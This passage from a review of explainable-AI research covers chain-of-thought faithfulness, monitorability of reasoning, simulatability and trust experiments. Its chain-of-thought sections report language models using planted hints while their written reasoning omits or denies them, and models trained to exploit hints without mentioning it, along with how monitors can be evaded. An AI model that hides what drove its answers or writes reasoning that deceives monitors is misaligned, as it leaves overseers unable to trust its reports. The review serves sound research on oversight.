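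Pinto and Paquette also argue that people cannot understand an explanation unless it is plausible. The asthma rule seems to be a counterexample, because the pneumonia team understood it and could therefore tell that something was wrong.

### The written reasoning of language models

Chatbots are much like the text generator trained on human reasons. Agarwal and colleagues note that language models learn first from trillions of words and word fragments of human writing, then from human ratings that reward coherent answers. This training produces plausible explanations by default, but neither stage compares an explanation with the computation behind the answer.

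Much of the debate concerns *chain of thought*, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. For example, a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with shorter sides of 5 and 12 cm might use Pythagoras' theorem to find that the third side is 13 cm, then add the three sides to get 30 cm. Writing out the steps often improves the answer, and developers train *reasoning models* to do it at length.

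Researchers sometimes treat a model's chain of thought as a record of how it got its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025. About 22% relied on the text as an account of the model's workings, either in their main method or in an argument about safety. Among the medical papers, 14 out of 35 did so.

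Hint experiments test this assumption. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice prompts in which the right answer to every example question had the same letter. As Barez and colleagues recount, the models often picked that letter even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The written explanations never mentioned the pattern and gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

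Chen and colleagues extended the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They put six types of hint into multiple-choice questions. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment on 12 models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with each type of hint pointing to a wrong answer. Young kept the 10,276 cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer and calculated

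faithfulness rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switched answers

The rate was 69.7% overall, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of the difference. The type of hint mattered a good deal:

| What the hint tells the model | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
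| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

These figures are much higher than Chen and colleagues', but they don't show that models have become more honest. DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies and scored 74.8% in Young's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a looser standard for what counts as acknowledgment. The rates also depend on the judge. Young's main judge was a language model that checked whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second procedure, which accepted certain keywords as sufficient, raised the overall rate to 82.6% and one model's rate from 68.3% to 98.9%. The rates are therefore useful for comparing models or hints within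 a study, but not for measuring how often reasoning is faithful in general.

Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer users see. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgment. A simpler possibility is that short answers to multiple-choice questions leave most things out. Either way, users who see only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

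### Incomplete or unfaithful?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that hint experiments confuse incomplete reasoning with false reasoning. Any short text has to leave out most of what happens inside a model, so reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete without being false. They ran other tests on reasoning that had failed the hint test. In one, they replaced the whole text with three dots and checked whether the model's answer changed. It changed more than 20% of the time in many settings, and as much as 60% in one, so the text had been contributing to the answer even though it never mentioned the hint.

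They also sampled each model's reasoning many times, because a model that omits the hint only for brevity should mention it in some samples. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 samples mentioned it rose to nearly 90% for one small model but stayed below 50% for the other two. For hints in metadata or visual markers, extra samples made little difference.

The 90% figure offers limited reassurance because a user normally reads one sample, not 16. If each sample had a one in eight chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be 1 − (7/8)¹⁶, or about 88%, but a single sample would leave out the hint seven times out of eight.

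The disagreement is partly about what faithfulness requires. Barez and colleagues accept that reasoning doesn't have to describe every internal step, but they require it to include all the *critical* causes of the answer. A hint that changes the answer looks like a critical cause, at least to an auditor. Zaman and Srivastava are right that omitting the hint doesn't make the rest of the text false.

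Some written reasoning misrepresents how a model reached its answer, rather than just leaving steps out. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation that ended in 4, but an analysis of its internal computation showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) mentions models that wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" while using the hint.

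### Reasoning that is good enough to monitor

A company that runs an AI agent may only want to know whether the agent is about to do something harmful. If the agent writes in its reasoning that it will trick a user into giving it control of a computer, a monitor (a person or another model) can raise the alarm, even if the reasoning describes the agent's computation poorly. *Monitorability* is how well a monitor can detect a particular behaviour from what a model writes.

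Baker and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should aim for monitorability instead of faithfulness. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind defend the same position in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025). They argue that nobody can measure faithfulness directly, because nobody can fully interpret a model's internal computation as reasoning. They also rely on earlier evidence that a model has to write down its reasoning to succeed at hard enough tasks. The text is then part of the computation, so a complicated plan would be difficult for the model to hide.

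This helps reconcile their optimism with the hint experiments. Copying a hinted answer takes no reasoning, so the model doesn't need to write about the hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarizes other work that is consistent with this explanation. Reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, but it can also be "performative", continuing long after the model has settled on an answer.

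Emmons and colleagues have a language model score a model's written reasoning from 0 to 4 on two properties. *Legibility* is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and *coverage* is whether it contains every step a person would need to reach the same output. They score reasoning only from correct answers to difficult questions, to avoid cases where the model was confused or didn't need to write its reasoning down. For five models from 2025, the average scores, converted to percentages, were between 97% and almost 100% for legibility and between 95% and 99% for coverage.

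Both scores are closer to measuring plausibility than they might appear, because a clear and complete derivation that the model made up after choosing its answer would get full marks. The argument that hard tasks force models to write their reasoning down is what connects the scores to the model's computation, and the scores don't test that argument. Emmons and colleagues also say that the scores can't replace tests against models trying to evade a monitor.

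A more direct approach is to test what a monitor can detect. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) uses a set of tests that Guan and colleagues published in 2025. In one kind, researchers change something in the input, check whether the model's behaviour changes, and then test whether a monitor can infer the change from what the model wrote. In another, the task is designed so that a solution must use a certain theorem, and the monitor has to find evidence of it.

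The result depends on the monitor as well as the model. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked models to find security flaws in code. They found some evidence that a reasoning step was connected to the computation, because removing a related direction from one model's internal state changed 15 of 59 verdicts, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. A jury of three language models had the code, the reasoning and the correct answer, yet it graded that model's analyses with an accuracy of only 0.42. Calling every analysis correct would have scored 0.53. Across three models, the jury identified only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses.

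In a second study, Li and colleagues gave models hints from an authority. A monitor correctly identified which answers had changed, but so did a simple rule based only on the final answer, so the monitor's success didn't show that the reasoning had helped. Anyone who claims that written reasoning makes a model easier to monitor should compare the monitor with one that cannot see the reasoning.

Probing a model's internal state may also be an alternative to monitoring its text. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports an experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin in which probes applied before a model wrote any reasoning predicted whether it would use a hint. These probes did as well as a monitor, a language model that read the full text. Probes applied after the reasoning did better than the monitor.

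### Training reasoning to look good

Developers can train a model to write better-looking reasoning, but this may make the reasoning less useful as evidence. If they penalise a model for writing that it intends to cheat, it might stop cheating, or it might keep cheating without writing about it, and the text would look the same in both cases.

A model's written reasoning can become uninformative even when nobody grades it. Chen and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes, in settings where the models could earn reward by exploiting hints. According to Young, the models learned to exploit the hints but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Other kinds of training may help, since Young also cites work in which training a model for consistent reasoning narrowed the gap between what it wrote and how it reached its answers.

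The choice of training target matters because a model can learn to pass a test without gaining the property the test was meant to measure. Zaman and Srivastava worry that developers will train models to mention hints, which would improve scores on hint experiments without making the rest of the reasoning more faithful. Legibility and coverage would have a similar problem as training targets, because a model could raise both by writing tidier derivations after it had chosen its answer. Emmons and colleagues recommend using their scores before release to check whether a change in training or design has made a model's reasoning harder to follow.

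## Simulatability: predicting the model

Simulatability concerns whether a person can predict what a model will do with the next input. A reader can find an explanation clear and convincing and still be unable to make that prediction. Researchers use the word in two senses.

Lipton called a model simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation to the output in reasonable time. For decision trees, which reach an output through a series of yes-or-no questions, this definition is ambiguous about whether the person must follow one path or grasp the whole tree. A full tree with 20 questions on each path has about a million endpoints. Anyone can follow the 20 questions for one loan applicant, but nobody can hold the whole tree in mind. A neural network with three inputs, two internal units and one output needs only eight multiplications. Lipton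 denied that trees, rule lists and linear models are interpretable by nature, since a large one can be harder to follow than a small network. He conceded that "reasonable" is subjective, but thought the limits of human cognition would keep the disagreement to within several orders of magnitude.

In the later sense, which applies to explanations, an explanation does well if it helps someone predict the model's outputs, even when the model is too large to work through by hand. Two tasks are standard. In *forward simulation*, a person predicts the output for a new input, such as whether a bank's model will approve the next applicant. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person sees an input and the model's output, then predicts the output after someone edits the input, such as whether the model would still refuse an applicant if she had two fewer late payments.

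The usual score is

simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Subtracting the accuracy people reach without explanations matters because they can often guess the model's decisions. If common sense lets participants predict 75% of a bank's decisions and explanations raise that to 80%, the explanations account for five percentage points of that accuracy.

### Five methods tested on students

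Hase and Bansal ran the first experiments that isolated how much explanations help people predict a model's output. They collected 2,166 predictions about two models from 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model judged film reviews positive or negative, and the other used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

The study compared LIME's weights with four other kinds of explanation. Anchor gives a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the model nearly always produces the same output. A prototype explanation shows the most similar known example, and a decision-boundary explanation shows a series of edits that would flip the output. The fifth combines the other four.

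In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the model's outputs for edited inputs before and after seeing explanations of the originals. The model was wrong on half of the inputs, so students couldn't do well just by giving the right answer.

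Without explanations, students correctly predicted about 63% of the outputs for reviews and 71% for records. LIME raised accuracy on records by 11.3 points, with a margin of error of 8.8. Prototypes raised accuracy on the counterfactual test by 9.5 points, with a margin of 8.6. None of the other 18 comparisons, of each method by type of data and by type of test, showed a clear effect. At the usual 5% threshold, 20 comparisons would produce one false positive on average if no method had any effect, so the two positive results need replication. Because the margins are wide, the study could also have missed real benefits.

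In one example, the model judged a review positive, and Anchor's rule was that the word "bittersweet" was enough for that output. The model judged the review negative after an edit that replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and made two other changes. Anchor's rule didn't help students predict this because it gave only a sufficient condition for a positive output, so it didn't cover reviews without the word. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 predictions for this review were correct after students saw explanations.

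Students also rated how well each explanation showed why the model "thought what it did". LIME and the combined explanations got the highest ratings, although the combined ones did not clearly improve accuracy. On film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Such ratings are therefore a poor substitute for testing whether an explanation helps people predict the model.

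### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

People might catch a model's mistakes more easily if they can predict its outputs. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help.

Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted price. Only the presentation of the model differed. It used either two features (number of bathrooms and floor area) or all eight, and people either saw the weights or did not. The two-feature model was simple enough to remember. It added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot to a fixed starting amount, and it was almost as accurate as the eight-feature model.

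In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. Those who saw the two-feature model with its weights guessed its predictions most accurately. Those who saw all eight weights were the least accurate, behind even people who saw no weights.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model did not account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so its price was far too high. People who had seen the weights corrected the price *less* than people who had not. The same happened in a second experiment with prices a tenth as high. On ordinary apartments, people followed the small visible model no more closely than the large hidden one, although they would have done better on average by accepting either model's price.

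Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran the other two experiments to find the reason. In the third, people priced every apartment themselves before they knew there would be a model, and the visible weights no longer did any harm. In the fourth, the difference came back, but it disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms. The researchers suspect that the display of weights distracted people from the apartment itself.

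There is also a simpler reason not to expect simulatability to help much with correcting mistakes. To correct a mistake, a person has to notice that something about the case is odd and have some idea of a better answer. Someone who can predict the model perfectly will predict its mistakes too, and may find them less surprising.

The participants were laypeople working with one simple model, so experts might do better. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose the odd apartments because they could see from the bathroom weight that the model would overprice them. Seeing a model's weights therefore seems to help someone looking for failures, even if it doesn't help someone pricing one apartment after another.

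### Explanations that give away the answer

An explanation can also raise prediction accuracy without describing how the model works. LIME's display includes the model's predicted probability, so anyone who sees it beside the test input can read the answer from it. Revealing the answer in this way is called *leakage*. Hase and Bansal avoided it by explaining one set of inputs and testing people on different inputs, or on edited versions of the explained ones.

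This is harder with free-text explanations, which often contain the answer. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, estimated that human-written explanations leaked the answer about 85% of the time on a set of common-sense questions and 97% of the time on a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another. They did not consider leakage a fault, but they wanted to know whether an explanation offered anything besides the answer.

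Their method uses a language model as the observer. It first tries to predict the output from the explanation alone, without the input. If it succeeds, the explanation counts as leaking. The adjusted score is then

LAS = ½ × (gain on leaking explanations + gain on non-leaking explanations)

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak, and the observer's accuracy rises by 20 points on those and not at all on the other 10. The ordinary gain is 18 points, almost all of which may be due to leakage, while the adjusted score is 10.

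Giving the groups equal weight stops the leaking explanations from dominating the score, but it makes the score noisy when nearly all explanations leak. At a leakage rate of 97%, three explanations in every hundred determine half of the score. The other half still comes from the leaking group, where the observer may be reading the answer off the explanation. Reporting the gain for each group separately would be more informative.

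### Language models as the reader

Researchers increasingly use a language model as the reader to avoid the cost of experiments on people. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) did this to compare methods that explain text classifiers through *concepts*. A concept here is a pattern in the classifier's internal state, which the reader sees as a short list of the words that activate it most.

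The test has three phases. The reader first gets a description of the task and, in some versions, the concepts that matter for each class. Next, the reader studies texts with the classifier's outputs and sometimes the concepts behind each output. Finally, the reader predicts the classifier's outputs for new texts without seeing explanations, which could leak the answers. The classifier is wrong on half of the selected texts.

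Poché and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the reader and ran 24,560 combinations of classifier, dataset, method and prompt for about $7. Scores from different combinations aren't comparable, so the researchers ranked methods by how often each beat the others under the same conditions. Three methods ranked above the no-explanation baseline and two ranked below it.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, September 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, was much less encouraging. It reproduced the broad ranking with new classifiers and readers, and extended the test to LIME and free-text explanations. Three of the four readers gained only a little from explanations, and the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, did not follow even that pattern.

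The readers seem to have classified the texts themselves. On several datasets, a reader scored above 0.7 given only the task description and the class names. A reader that always gave the right answer would have scored 0.5, because the classifier was wrong half the time. To reach 0.7, the reader must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, presumably because the texts the classifier got wrong were also hard for the reader.

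The quality of the explanations also made little difference. One classifier sorted short biographies by occupation. For the class "dentist", one method produced a concept with words such as "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another produced "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor". Readers got the same average score, 0.712, with either method's concepts.

The original ConSim study had already addressed part of this problem. Some of its tests replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_0", so that readers had to learn what the labels meant instead of relying on general knowledge. In this setting, Poché and colleagues tried a deliberately empty explanation that only named the predicted class, pairing Class_0 with the concept "surgeon". It beat every real method, although it contained nothing about how the classifier recognised surgeons.

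Withholding explanations at test time does not prevent this leakage, because the reader learns what the labels mean in the second phase, then classifies the new texts by itself. Disguising the class names in the explanations would not fully prevent it either, because synonyms would reveal them. Poché and colleagues recommend including the empty explanation as a baseline, using several readers, testing more of the cases that the classifier gets wrong, and choosing tasks that are hard to solve from general knowledge. The clearest gains came when the classes were emotions that are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance.

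Their readers were fairly small models, with up to 15 billion parameters, and did not reason before answering. Stronger readers might use explanations better, but they would also be better at the task without them.

### Do a model's own explanations help?

Counterfactual simulation is a natural way to test language models' explanations of their own answers. If an explanation gives a patient's age as the reason for an answer, changing the age should change the answer more often than changing something else. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) introduced this approach for free-text explanations and found that models' answers to edited questions often didn't fit their explanations.

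The edits to the question must be chosen carefully. Suppose a model outputs the explanation that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1. Changing the question to whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill mostly tests whether the observer knows what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, avoided artificial edits by using pairs of real records that differed in at most two features. Their 7,000 pairs covered topics such as heart disease, staff turnover and income, along with moral dilemmas about car accidents. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and used five other language models as readers. They also adjusted the gain for how much room there was to improve:

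normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 6 of a possible 20 points, or 30%.

Every model's explanations helped readers predict its answers, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11% to 37% after normalisation. But between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five readers made the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men. Normalised gains were lowest on these moral questions, at 6%, and highest on diabetes, at 43%.

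Some of this inconsistency could be random, since a model may answer the same question differently on another run. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing faithfulness tests are unsuitable for models' own explanations partly because the tests don't account for this. Mayne and colleagues estimated that, for two models, a reader who knew each model's most likely answer to every question would have achieved normalised gains of 78% and 91%, compared with about 35% for readers who had the explanations. Randomness therefore accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

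Better prediction might still come from information about the task rather than about the model. Mayne and colleagues tested this by swapping each explanation for one from a different model that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family, and by between 1.7 and 3 points for the other four families. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some private knowledge of their own reasoning. They may be right, but roughly nine-tenths of the gain remained after the swap, so most of it is weak evidence of self-knowledge. This doesn't show that the original explanations were false, because the other models may have used the same criteria.

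Human readers have benefited less from explanations. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to edited yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could easily be noise in a study of this size. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Two language models that took a similar test gained about 15 and 30 percentage points in accuracy.

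The participants' comments suggest that people predicted GPT-4's answers well when an explanation gave a criterion that also covered the edited question, and badly when it gave a memorable detail that didn't. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant wrongly inferred from it that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

The language-model reader agreed with people's predictions only about 60% of the time. A gain measured with such a reader is therefore weak evidence that people will benefit. It is more relevant when the user is a language model, such as an automated monitor that has to predict what another model will do.

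### Designs that make a model easier to predict

If people have to run the model themselves, its size matters more than its type. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest this could be useful for field workers who apply decision rules. They tested two linear models of the same form, and people could simulate the one with two visible weights but struggled with the one with eight. Short rule lists, shallow trees and formulas with few features are the obvious designs, if leaving the rest out does not lose too much.

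In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. They class decision trees and *symbolic regression*, which searches for a formula that fits the data, as simulatable. They put linear models in a different category because each weight has its own meaning, even if there are too many weights to work through. Methods that search explicitly for the smallest adequate tree or formula took much longer to train. The extra training time is usually worthwhile for a model that people will apply by hand for years.

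The amount of context seems to matter a good deal for explanations of larger models. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) explained three language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. A fourth model then predicted the three models' answers to other questions about the same passages. The table gives the range of gains across the three models.

| Explanation of the first answer | Gain in exactly correct predictions |
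|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning before answering | 18.4 to 24.0 points |
| The most influential sentence in the passage | 9.9 to 16.9 points |
| An influential sentence plus its most influential words | 8.1 to 8.9 points |
| The model's justification after answering | 2.8 to 4.5 points |
| Influential text rewritten in fluent prose | 1.7 to 2.4 points |
| The most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 points |

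A single word was almost useless, and fluent prose did not help. The step-by-step reasoning did best, but much of its value came from general information about the passage. Llama's reasoning raised accuracy by 24.0 points when the reader was predicting Llama, and by an average of 18.2 points when predicting the other two models. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning also depends on the task. Hong and Roth's study of yes-or-no questions found no such advantage.

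Contrasts are another natural choice. A counterfactual explanation shows how the model responds to one edited input, and it identifies a change that alters the prediction, which Anchor's rule about "bittersweet" did not. The evidence for contrasts is thin so far. In Hase and Bansal's study, decision-boundary explanations, which are a kind of contrast, raised accuracy on edited inputs by only 2.5 points, with a margin of error of 11.6. One difficulty was that students had to judge whether the edit in the explanation resembled the edit in the test. Contrasts are more likely to help if they cover the changes whose effects users need to predict.

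## Trust and appropriate reliance

More than half of the researchers and practitioners whom Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed wanted explanations to enhance trust. That is a poor goal by itself, because a hospital with a bad diagnostic model does not want its doctors to trust the model more, and a supplier could raise their trust just by making the screen look better. The hospital needs its doctors to trust the model where it works and distrust it elsewhere.

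### Warranted trust

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al.) uses the term *contract* for the particular thing a person trusts a model to do. A lender might trust a credit model to predict defaults accurately without trusting it to treat every group of applicants alike.

Jacovi and Miller conclude that trust in a model's correctness is really trust that one can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions about loan applicants and is right half the time, no better than a coin toss. An explanation then shows that the model is usually right about applicants with long credit histories and usually wrong about the rest. The model's accuracy hasn't changed, but a loan officer now knows when to rely on it.

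A model is *trustworthy* with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. Trust is *warranted* if the model's trustworthiness causes it. People who trust polished interfaces will often end up trusting accurate models, because developers with large budgets tend to produce both. Their trust is still unwarranted, because it would stay the same if the interface ran a worse model.

This definition suggests a test in which the researcher measures users' trust, makes the model better or worse, and measures their trust again. The more their trust changes, the more of it was warranted. Distrust is likewise warranted if the model's inability to keep the contract causes it. The pneumonia team's distrust of the model with the asthma rule was warranted in this sense.

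Jacovi and Miller add that trust requires something to be at stake. If users would lose nothing from a wrong output, asking whether they trust the model measures very little. They sorted the datasets in the ERASER benchmark by how much effort each task takes and whether a mistake would matter, and found only two or three suitable for studying trust.

Warranted trust can come from a model's reasoning or from its track record. Reasoning only helps people who can judge it, so a layperson can read a small decision tree for a specialist medical task and still have no basis for trusting it. A track record is useful only if the test cases resemble the cases the model will later face. Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020) point out in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* that explanations cannot guarantee that a medical model is fair or robust. They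 also recommend extensive validation, including on outside data, and reports on data quality.

### What people say and what they do

*Reliance* is whether people accept or override a model's output. Researchers often ask people how much they trust a model because questionnaires are easy to run, but the answers are a poor measure of reliance.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, asked 300 people to imagine working in a university's student support office. Participants judged which of 15 students were likely to drop out, with advice from a simulated AI that was right about 11 of them, and then filled in a trust questionnaire. The correlation between reported trust and how often people followed the advice was 0.25, so differences in trust accounted for only about 6% of the variation in how often they followed it. People who said they knew little about the subject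 reported less trust in the AI but followed its advice just as often as others did.

This is partly because people can agree with a model without trusting it. Someone who already believes a student will drop out will accept the same prediction from an AI, whether or not they trust the AI.

*Over-reliance* means accepting wrong outputs, and *under-reliance* means rejecting right ones. A single acceptance rate can't distinguish them. For example, suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases. When a person ignores its output and decides alone, she is right 60% of the time, whether or not the model was right.

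| What she accepts | Correct by accepting | Correct by deciding alone | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of all outputs | 56 | 18 | 74 |
| 90% of all outputs | 72 | 6 | 78 |
| Every output | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| 90% of right outputs, 40% of wrong ones | 72 | 12 | 84 |

Going from 70% to 90% acceptance adds four correct decisions because she defers more often to a model that is more accurate than she is. She is no better at judging when the model errs. Deferring more often can never take her above 80 correct decisions, which she could reach by accepting every output without looking. To reach 84, she has to accept right outputs more often than wrong ones.

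If *r* is the share of right outputs she accepts and *w* is the share of wrong ones, then

correct decisions = 60 + 32r − 12w

If a person who is right 60% of the time decides 100 cases alone, she will get about 60 right. If a model advises her and is right on 80 of the cases, accepting those 80 outputs gains her about 32 correct decisions, because she would have got 40% of them wrong herself. Accepting the 20 wrong outputs loses her about 12, because she would have got 60% of them right. An explanation that makes her accept more outputs, right and wrong alike, will therefore raise her score, so a higher score doesn't show that the explanation improved her judgement.

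The same judgement can reduce accuracy when the model is better. If the model were right in 98 cases and she still accepted 90% of right outputs and 40% of wrong ones, she would get about 95 right, three fewer than the model alone. She would catch one or two errors but replace several right answers with wrong ones.

One weakness of over-reliance and under-reliance as measures is that they depend on how each decision turned out. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine two identical loan applications that a model recommends approving. One borrower repays and the other defaults. A lender who approves both has made the same decision twice, but by these definitions has relied on the model appropriately once and over-relied on it once. Fok and Weld would rather ask whether the person accepted the output when the model could be *expected* to do better. Comparing *r* with *w*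 over many cases still shows whether someone can tell good outputs from bad ones, but eliminating over-reliance is an impossible target when outcomes depend partly on chance.

### Experiments on people and AI working together

Several early studies found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI in these studies was much more accurate than the people. In one experiment by Lai and colleagues, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy alone and 75% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was 87% accurate. People could have improved by deferring to the AI more often, as in the second row of the table.

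Bansal and colleagues therefore chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online, around 100 per condition. Participants either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered reasoning questions from a law school entrance test, and they were paid extra for beating the AI. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted either words that influenced the AI's answer or a passage a person had picked out. For the law school questions, it was a short written argument.

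On the beer reviews, people alone were 82% accurate and the AI alone was 84% accurate. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and doing better together than either does alone is called *complementary performance*. Highlighting the words behind the AI's answer gave 88%. On all three tasks, no kind of explanation clearly improved on showing the confidence alone. Passages chosen by a person did no better than those chosen by LIME, so low-quality explanations are unlikely to be the whole problem.

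The overall averages hid two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer tended to do better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, so both *r* and *w* went up. On the book reviews, explanations instead raised accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot those errors without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing obvious mistakes taught them to rely on the AI less.

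They also tried an *adaptive* explanation, which added evidence for the other answer when the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their final accuracy did not improve.

### Ratings and simplified tasks

If the real task takes a lot of resources to test, a researcher may use a *proxy task*, a measurable task that stands in for it. A common proxy task is predicting the model's output, which is the usual test of simulatability. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) checked whether such a task gives the same results as real decisions.

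Researchers showed people 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI's decisions about whether each meal's fat content exceeded a stated percentage. The AI was right 75% of the time. One kind of explanation showed four plates that the AI classed as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised. In the proxy task, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. In the real task, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them saw both kinds of explanation.

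| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: preferred this AI | 62% | 38% |
| Proxy task: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Real task: preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |
| Real task: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real task: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

A designer going by people's preferences would have chosen the similar plates after the proxy task but the ingredients after the real task. People's predictions in the proxy task showed no difference between the two kinds of explanation. In the real task, people also trusted the ingredients more, and were much more likely to follow the AI when it was wrong if they saw them. Each person saw only about three errors with each kind of explanation, but Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

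The researchers suspect that the difference comes from effort. People have to study an explanation to predict an AI's decision from it, but they can ignore it when deciding about a meal. A follow-up supports this: when eleven people did the real task while thinking aloud, which made them pay attention, eight preferred the similar plates, as participants had in the proxy task.

Explanations improved average accuracy on the real task from 68% to 74%. But the AI alone scored 75%, so people would have done slightly better by accepting all of its answers.

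### Explanations that people barely read

A person who skims an explanation can't use it to catch an error. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 283 people did the student dropout task. They made a first choice, saw the AI's answer, usually with an explanation, and then made a final choice. For some participants, one explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong option. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it.

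That figure probably overstates how little people read, because the instruction appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice. People spent roughly half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them. But the errors that most need catching are those that the person and the AI both make, and people gave the explanation the least attention in those cases.

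When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong, so they were somewhat able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Their final accuracy was 72.3%, compared with the AI's 73%.

The format of the explanation affected how often people switched, even though all three formats (coloured highlights, a bar chart and a paragraph of text) showed which features had influenced the AI. Text was the most persuasive for people with no previous experience of AI. They switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong, so the text convinced them without helping them judge whether the AI was right. People with experience of AI switched 51% and 37% of the time. Spillner and colleagues found these differences while exploring their data after the experiment, so the findings need confirming.

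### Raising trust with a misleading explanation

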